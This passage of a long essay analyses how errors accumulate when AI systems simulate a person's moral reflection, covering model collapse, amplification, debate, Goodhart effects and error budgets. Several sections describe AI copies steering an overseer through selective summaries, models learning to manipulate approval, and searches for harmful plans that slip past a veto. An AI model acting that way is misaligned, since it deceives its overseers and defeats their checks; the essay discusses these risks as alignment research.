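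Sampling alone can eliminate a rare kind of thought. Suppose that 1% of Ana's thoughts about farming involve pigs being bored, and that each model is trained on 100 thoughts sampled from the previous one. The chance that the first sample includes no thoughts about boredom is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model never has such a thought, and neither does any later model.

Verdicts disappear in the same way. Suppose the first model matches Ana perfectly, giving verdict A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and each later model exactly copies the proportions in 100 verdicts from its predecessor. The proportions drift at random until one verdict disappears, which takes about 120 generations on average. There is a 70% chance that the final model always gives A, and a 30% chance that it always gives B. The copying favors neither verdict, yet the final model has lost all of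 Ana's uncertainty, so an AI that ran 100 copies of it to look for disagreement would find none.

Real data pulls each new model back. Suppose each new model matches the average of its training data, plus an error of 0.001 that is always in the same direction, on the scale where 1 is the distance to a stranger. If 10% of the data is real, the old gap shrinks by a tenth before the new error is added, so L is 0.9.

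| Training data for each new model | Gap after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | 1 |
| 1% real, 99% from the last model | 0.1 |
| 10% real, 90% from the last model | 0.01 |
| The original real data plus equal amounts from every model so far | 0.0075 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on replacing the old data, and that models do much better if the data accumulate. The last row resembles the accumulating case. In this simple model the gap still grows, but after a million generations it is only 0.014.

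*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models learn from synthetic data alone, and that adding real data in each generation can reduce it. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the output of diffusion models, which turn noise into data step by step, stayed stable when 90% of each generation's data was fresh. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports a proof that the error stays limited if the share of real data isn't negligible and the training procedure is itself stable.

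Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) that collapse persists even in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, accumulation prevents it only under certain mathematical conditions. Researchers may disagree partly because they define collapse differently. With 10% real data, the gap in the table never exceeds 0.01, which one researcher could call stability and another a permanent loss ten times as large as a single generation's error.

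The most alarming rate comes from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis that gives a lower bound on the total variation distance after T generations without real data. The bound rises with T² at first, like the worst case in behaviour cloning. This seems too fast for the simplest case, a single bell curve that each generation re-estimates from 10,000 samples. After 2,000 generations, the formula requires a distance of at least 0.63, but random drift in the curve's centre and width produces only about 0.2. The rate therefore probably holds only under further conditions. The thesis agrees with the other work that even 1% of real data changes how the distance grows.

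Most of these experiments keep the share of real data fixed, but in practice it may shrink. *ForTIFAI* (2025) lowers the share from 100% to about 15% over six stages and counts the rounds of synthetic training before a model's performance drops below a threshold.

For a simulated Ana, real data means Ana's own thoughts, and none exist for year 40. The loop involves her in every round, which is an advantage over training on model output alone. But she only splits questions and combines answers, and only for questions she can follow today. The models produce the sub-answers, where her rarer opinions would have to be preserved.

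### Hidden errors and Christiano's replies

Critics of the loop worry most about errors that no copy detects, because the next round puts such an error into thousands of copies. Each copy applies the error to a different question, and the new model learns from all the results.

One critic traces such errors to the person's memories. Suppose Ana rejects a sub-answer about slaughterhouses because she once worked in one and knows the answer is wrong. The new model is trained only on the text of the question and her decision, so it may learn to treat answers about slaughterhouses as unreliable. Christiano reportedly considers this a problem for machine learning generally, not for the loop in particular. He may be right, but other uses of machine learning don't feed the mistake back into the training data ten times.

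To catch hidden errors, Christiano would have Ana and the copies repeatedly look for questions on which the new model behaves badly. If a search misses a real flaw 10% of the time, five independent searches all miss it only once in 100,000. So by repeating the search, a group that is only good on average could become nearly certain of finding a flaw. Another participant in the discussion objected that the group might search well for flaws in most models and still miss the one in its own successor, in which case repeating the search wouldn't help.

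In a 2018 critique, Yudkowsky questioned whether a system made of good parts must itself be good. If many kind people each did one small step of a long calculation by hand, their kindness would not affect the result, because none of them would know what they were calculating. Likewise, people who each spend a day thinking about one fragment of a problem may together run a process that nobody understands.

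Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming that anything built from good parts is good. In his view, a system goes wrong when something in it is optimizing for the wrong goal. He wanted to start with weak models that don't optimize for the wrong goal, combine them without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He agreed that if the group ended up searching for whatever its members would approve, he would face the original problem again. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether thinking can be divided into small pieces, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would resolve it.

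Yudkowsky also asked how quickly the guarantee disappears as the imitation becomes less exact, and the answer depends on the kind of inexactness. A copy of Christiano whose only difference was an IQ five points lower would probably be safe, but a copy that merely convinced people it was human could have any flaw that people can't detect. Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was implausible. He hoped for imitations that make plenty of ordinary mistakes without starting to pursue different goals.

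The survey comparisons suggest that this hope is optimistic for a simulated Ana. The models in those studies were more consistent in their politics than the participants and less generous with money. These are differences in what the simulated people want, not just in how capable they are, and a loop that tolerates only lapses of competence would pass them from one model to the next.

Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) argues that there is no clear property for each round of the loop to preserve. A spam filter is safe as long as all it can do is sort mail. Each new model takes on harder tasks with more options open to it, so the last model's safety at its own tasks tells us little about whether the new one is safe. Armstrong also doubts that Ana would really be in charge, since she depends on the copies for summaries and can't check them all. Copies that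 share a bias could steer her without lying, by choosing which facts to mention.

Selection could make this worse. Suppose Ana lets several copies work on a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan she likes. The next model then learns to produce whatever wins her approval fastest, and Armstrong thought a few more rounds would yield models very good at manipulating her. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a similar 2026 finding, that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. Armstrong described the whole loop as a random walk through possible minds, with no reason to expect it to end anywhere good.

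A reader answered that Christiano relies on corrigibility, a disposition to help the user and keep them in control. A model with slightly wrong values might manipulate Ana into accepting them, but a model that is slightly wrong about how to be helpful would still let her correct it. The reader admitted that this advantage might not be real, and that corrigibility may be as hard to learn as values are. Christiano saw many possible problems with his use of the idea, but he did not see why inconsistent human values should be one of them.

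Corrigibility helps less with a simulated century of reflection than with an assistant. The real Ana can correct a model that shows her its work only as long as she can judge that work, and the loop is mainly useful for questions where she no longer can.

### Conclusions that rest on small differences

Debate, another method that splits hard questions into easier ones, has led to a more exact account of when errors in the pieces matter. Two AI systems argue about a claim, narrowing the disagreement until a person can judge what is left. In the original version, the one who doubted the claim had to find the flaw. A dishonest opponent could split an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody could say which was false, even if both knew that one of them was. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules as follows:

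1. Alice, the prover, states a claim and splits the argument for it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says in which direction.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob now only has to give probabilities that Alice can't show to be wrong, instead of finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can find such probabilities with not much more computation than Alice uses. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give all her subclaims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

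But Bob can also use low probabilities against a correct argument. So an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't much change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 20 independent subclaims to be true. Lowering the probability of each subclaim from 99% to 96% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 82% to 44%, so the argument is unstable. An argument can be stable if its conclusion needs at least six of ten independent subclaims to be true. Lowering the probability of each from 80% to 77% then lowers the probability of the conclusion only from 97% to 94%.

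The requirement limits which truths Alice can establish, but an honest Bob still wins on average against a false argument, even an unstable one. If the only practical way to split up a true claim is unstable, the method rejects the claim because it can't distinguish it from a false claim with a similar argument. One stable way to split the claim is enough. In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem that came from their first definition of stability. That definition limited changes in the probability of one subclaim given others. The new one limits changes in the probability of each subclaim by itself.

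Moral reflection produces many unstable arguments. Ana might conclude that people should stop fishing because there is a 51% chance that fish suffer, when she would have concluded the opposite at 49%. Or she might reason that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an enormous catastrophe outweighs everything else, although a one-in-ten-million chance would not. A simulated person who makes even a small error in each judgment can't be relied on for such conclusions. A rule that accepts only stable arguments would leave these questions undecided, including some that the real Ana might have answered correctly after careful thought.

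In the training loop, stability would lower R′. If Ana accepts only arguments whose conclusions barely move when the sub-answers move a little, most small errors in the copies' answers won't affect hers. A completely wrong sub-answer can still change the result, especially if several copies get it wrong together. The theorems also define human judgment on the simplest questions as correct, so if Ana misjudges what an hour of a pig's life is worth, an honest debate will confirm her mistake.

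## Set how much error the result can tolerate

Suppose a simulated Ana values an hour of a pig's life at nine-tenths of what the real Ana would settle on after her century of thought. How much harm this does depends on how people use her conclusions. If an AI adopts them as a goal and pursues that goal as far as it can, the error affects every decision about pigs. If the AI only uses them to veto plans that would appal her, the error will rarely matter. A living person who reads them as advice can disagree. If they are a first draft, used mainly to produce a better procedure, the next draft might remove the error.

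### A goal to maximize

*Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, gives the best-known reason to fear small errors. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, our dislike of repetition. It would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of helping a friend but not care whether any friend was helped. He thought losing any one of several values could make the future worthless, though not every loss would.

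*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In its example, the designers of a system that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. People's attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The last two are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize the first two.

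Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total value rises from 16 to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Pursuing the incomplete goal helps at first, so early success doesn't show that it is safe.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process settles, the omitted features end up at their minimum. If that minimum is low enough, the total can fall below any given level, provided that gains in some features can't make up for endless losses in others. The model assumes that all the features compete for the same resources, but they don't always. For example, someone pointed out in a discussion of *On the fragility of values* that the modern world produces plenty of carbon dioxide without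 aiming to.

A simulated person can also lose a value during the simulation. If small errors gradually erase Ana's love for her sister, an AI that maximized Ana's final values would treat her sister the way the recommender treated diversity.

Errors can also differ from one plan to the next. Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulated Ana overrates one plan in 10,000, chosen at random, by a random amount of up to 1,000, and rates the rest exactly right. The AI picks the plan with the highest rating.

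| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is overrated | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Comparing more plans helps until the search starts to find plans that Ana mistakenly overrates. After that, comparing more makes the result worse, and an AI that compares 100,000 plans does no better than one that picks at random. If the overrated plans were also worse than average, the AI would do worse than random.

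This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it lowers the true value, possibly without limit. Which one occurs depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extremely good plans. A quantity has a light tail if extreme values quickly become very rare, as with people's heights, and a heavy tail if they don't, as with wealth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that if both the true values and the errors have light tails, the kind of effect is the same whether or not the errors depend on the true values. They also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which optimizing too hard makes the result worse.

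The average one-step error therefore can't show whether a simulated Ana's conclusions are safe to maximize. The survey experiments offer little reassurance, because some errors were large even when summary scores were good.

### How much a safe goal would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves the most general recent result, a theorem about any fixed goal that scores only outcomes. Its baseline is the value of acting with no knowledge of the world or of what people want. For example, a robot with random controls would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, which is far worse. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

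Marklund and colleagues prove that a goal can keep a very capable agent above the threshold only if it contains at least D/p bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest chance that any particular outcome turns out to be achievable, and D measures how far the threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The bound divides by p because the goal has to identify enough good outcomes that the agent can probably achieve at least one. For an AI that writes and maintains a company's software, they think this might take millions or billions of outcomes, each needing terabytes to describe.

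The formula can also give much smaller numbers. If the threshold is 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. Even if only one outcome in a billion is achievable, the goal needs about 2.3 billion bits, which is less than 300 megabytes. So the requirement is impractical only if good outcomes are extremely rare. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement would usually stay about as large.

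Indirect definitions have an advantage here. A list of principles might contain a few thousand bits, whereas Christiano's definition includes the data from a whole brain. But only information about what Ana would value is relevant, and nobody knows how much of that a brain scan contains or how much would remain after a million approximate steps.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalize the agent for straying from its harmless starting behaviour, and show that for any amount of information, however small, some combination of goal and degree of optimization does better than that behaviour. In the table of plans, around 1,000 comparisons is one such degree of optimization. But the theorem gives no method for finding it. In the table it depends on how often Ana overrates a plan, which testers would struggle to measure because such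 errors are rare.

Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to look for something good enough across the range of things they might turn out to want, rather than the best possible future. He compared this to "emergency first aid" and thought it might need only a rough extrapolation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the system's goal at regular intervals in response to what it has done so far. They prove that in their model this can benefit people even if the system behaves as badly as its current goal allows. This method requires people who can notice what is being lost.

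### Small errors that do little harm

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) disputes that an AI with slightly wrong values would lead to disaster. People would probably still differ from one another after unlimited reflection, and one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. So "human values" covers a range of values. If an AI's values fall within that range, the result should be no worse on average than letting some other person decide the future. Nobody knows how far outside the range an AI's values could be without disaster.

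Grace also objects to the word "fragile". Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole value, and human faces are fragile in that sense too, because a face without a nose doesn't look right. But AI systems that learn from many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but she doubts that a system trained on a lot of human data would.

The recommender example supports her. Suppose that the designers do include diversity and well-being, but give them too little weight:

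| Weight on the two features, compared with the correct weight | Total value once the system finishes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0 |
| 90% | 19.97 |
| 50% | 19.0 |
| 10% | 15.5 |
| 0% | 14.1 |

A 10% error does almost no harm, because near the best allocation a small shift of resources makes little difference. If the simulated Ana's error about pigs is like this, it would do little harm even as part of a goal to maximize. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out completely, and that the danger lies in defining them.

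It is hard to tell whether a value has lost some of its weight or all of it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical and negative utilitarians, who are alike in many ways and often belong to the same communities. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while strict negative utilitarians care only about suffering. Given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. In everyday life both try to relieve pain, so a test of ordinary questions might not reveal that a simulated Ana had become a negative utilitarian.

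Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers Grace's points or that they disappear if the argument for risk is stated slightly differently. For simulated reflection, the weakest part of her case is probably the comparison with faces. A system that draws faces has seen a huge number of them, but no system can see that many examples of the fortieth year of a reflection.

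Some people make a related argument for instructing an AI in ordinary language and having it work out what they mean. Language is redundant, so a reader can usually understand a sentence with one wrong word, while one wrong symbol can ruin a formal definition. They expect misunderstandings to end less like a universe of paperclips and more like the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people so thoroughly that they leave them no freedom. One sceptic did not see why using language would make the rest of the system's reasoning more tolerant of errors. Redundancy helps with isolated slips, but not if the AI has a biased idea of what people mean, because the bias affects how it reads every sentence.

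### If only a few futures are nearly as good as possible

Grace's argument compares an AI's values with another person's. But the future other people would choose might itself fall far short of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that it probably would, unless someone deliberately aimed at the best outcome.

Under one definition, a future is "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, meaning one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. By this definition, a future has less than half that value if a 50-50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction would be preferable to it.

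They think such futures are rare because a future's value may be the product of several factors. A world could do well on freedom, happiness and diversity and still lose most of its value by mistreating digital minds. In their toy model, the value of the future is five random numbers between 0 and 1 multiplied together. Each number averages 0.5, but the average future is worth about 0.03. The best future in a thousand is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

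If they are right, small errors like those in the recommender example can compound into a large loss. In that example, giving two features half their proper weight reduced the total by 5%. If the value of the future were a product of 20 factors and the simulated Ana made a mistake of that size in each, only 36% of the value would remain (0.95^20). To keep 90%, she would have to get about 99.5% of the value of every factor.

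Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best uses of resources may be far better than almost all others, just as a few experiences seem much more valuable than the rest. If every galaxy counts equally, an ideal civilization confined to the Milky Way would have only one twenty-billionth of the available value. That weakens the case for robustness, because an AI that divided its resources between a correct goal and a mistaken one would lose whatever share went to the mistaken one.

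*No Easy Eutopia* lists a wrong process of reflection among the flaws that could ruin a future, since the first people able to make their values permanent might do so without reflecting on them. Values might also drift until they were worthless. So avoiding reflection isn't a safe alternative to simulating it badly.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model's factors, which lie between 0 and 1, can never produce a future worse than extinction, although such futures are easy to imagine. Some errors would then be worse than the model allows. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, someone notes that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be far better than the world today. Forethought's companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), adds that a narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Very few ways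 of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people aim to build them.

An AI would use the simulation to help it aim, so a narrow target makes the simulation's accuracy more important. But how much error Ana can tolerate depends on the gambles she would take. If she would rather be sure of a free, happy and peaceful solar system than take a 60-40 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, she doesn't consider that solar system nearly worthless compared with the best future, so she can tolerate more error.

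### When the AI only says no

A veto needs less accuracy than a goal. Yudkowsky also thought that ruling out a narrow set of futures should require less agreement than steering humanity into one. His cheesecake example shows why a veto can tolerate more error. Suppose that a correct guess is worth 1, and keep the 80% chance that our future selves will treasure cheesecake. Filling everyone's life with cheesecake loses 1 if the guess is wrong, so it gains 0.6 on average. Protecting existing cheesecakes loses only 0.01 if the guess is wrong, so it gains about 0.8 on average.

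If the simulation was badly off and the real chance is 40%, promoting cheesecake loses 0.2 on average, while protecting it still gains about 0.39, so the error reverses only the decision about promoting it.

A mistaken veto does little harm only if leaving things alone does little harm, and that may not be true of animal farming. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe tens of billions of animals living in misery every year, and point out that most moral views see some ongoing catastrophe in today's world. If the real Ana would conclude that animal farming should end, a mistaken veto on ending it would do a great deal of harm.

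A veto also works reliably only if the plans weren't selected for their ability to get past it. Suppose the simulated Ana fails to object to one harmful plan in 10,000. If the AI occasionally proposes a harmful plan by accident, she will almost always stop it, but if it searches a million harmful plans for ones she accepts, it will find about a hundred.

While writing the essay, Yudkowsky moved the asymmetry from CEV's starting rules to the features that people might add later. He thought that strong protection against "yes" would make the rules too hard to replace, because people would need near-unanimity to remove the requirement for near-unanimity.

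### When people still decide

Advice tolerates more error because a person can reject it. If 20% of a simulated Ana's recommendations are wrong, and the real Ana accepts 90% of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones, about 12% of the recommendations she follows will be wrong. She can reduce the harm further by first trying the recommendations she can undo.

Yudkowsky nevertheless didn't want CEV to give advice. He guessed that people would be worse off if it argued with them or showed them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. Otherwise, they might one day ask their extrapolated selves a question and learn that the only way they know to answer questions is to ask their extrapolated selves. The same worry applies to Ana if she consults the simulation every day, because she would do less and less of the reflection it was supposed to match.

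### A first draft that can replace itself

Yudkowsky also tolerated errors because people could replace the first version of CEV. It only had to be precise enough to run and good enough to answer very hard questions, including what code humanity would want to run in its place. A person can't start with the judgment of their wisest possible self, but they can ask what they would count as wisdom if they knew more, and then consult a version of themselves who is wise by that standard.

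Whether rewriting the procedure removes an error depends on whether it also improves the simulation. Suppose 54% of humanity, after reflection, would want the procedure to take account of animals' interests, but the simulation is biased towards present opinion by 7 percentage points and reports 47%. The first draft leaves the animals out. If later drafts use the same model of the same people, simulated support stays at 47%, which is too low to change the omission. If the first draft instead leads to a better model that halves the bias, simulated support rises to 50.5% and the second draft includes the animals.

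Errors that vary randomly from one draft to the next are less dangerous, as long as every decision is reversible. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the simulation would give the wrong majority 16% of the time, and the next draft would probably correct it. But if any draft could permanently exclude animals, the chance of this happening within ten drafts would be 82%. Yudkowsky wanted no irreversible steps in the first draft, but guessed that the second would contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that humanity could never repeal.

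Errors about who gets a say are especially hard to undo, because people who are wrongly excluded have no vote in the next round. Yudkowsky considered it a real possibility that, if 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they would vote to exclude the other 20%. A simulation that made people somewhat more selfish than they are, as language models did in the economic games, could produce such a majority where none exists.

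The designers could require more than a bare majority for any change. If the simulation's percentages are off by at most 7 points, a threshold of 57% blocks any change that fewer than half of the real people want. But it can also block one that 63% want. The higher threshold also leaves the first draft's mistakes in place more often, which is the inertia that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

### An error budget

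Once people have decided how large a final error they can accept, they can work out how accurate each step has to be. Take a reflection of 10,000 steps and a tolerated final gap of 0.05, where 1 is the typical distance between two strangers' views. With the same recurrence as before, in which each step multiplies the old gap by L and adds a new error ε, these are the largest errors allowed per step:

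| Contraction factor L | If all errors push in the same direction | If errors point in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |
| 1.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

For L = 0.99, a step error of 0.0005 is small enough for any number of steps, because the gap never grows beyond 0.05. For L = 1, the allowance in the middle column shrinks in proportion to the length of the reflection. For L = 1.01, no simulation could meet the requirement, but the allowance would rise to 0.0003 if the real Ana checked the simulation every 100 steps and put it back exactly where she would have been. Language models are a long way from any of these figures. Their step error in the survey experiments was 0.07 by the lower estimate, which is larger than the whole tolerated gap.

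A first draft only has to end up on the right side of a boundary, so its final gap can be larger. In the earlier example with two attractors, if Ana starts at 0.2, she still reaches verdict A with errors of up to 0.0019 towards B at every step, nearly four times the 0.0005 allowed for L = 0.99. But if she starts at 0.45, close to the boundary, the errors can be only about 0.0005.

Rare disasters need a separate limit. Suppose ordinary outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the worst outcome of maximizing the simulated Ana's conclusions would be a loss of 1,000, and people accept an average loss of 0.01. The chance of the worst outcome must stay below one in 100,000. If one permanent mistake is enough to cause it, the simulation can make no more than about one such mistake in a billion steps. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to compare about three billion steps with the real Ana's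 and find no permanent mistakes. By comparison, the survey experiment with interviews covered about 158,000 answers.

The same limit could be much easier to meet if the simulated Ana only had to veto bad plans. Suppose a human planner proposes one plan, and one in 1,000 such plans would lead to the worst outcome. She would then need to catch only 99% of the disastrous plans, and testers could show that she does by giving her about 300 of them, if she rejected them all. People would have to be able to recognize the test plans as disastrous already, so the test would provide little evidence about whether she catches disasters that only become apparent after long reflection.
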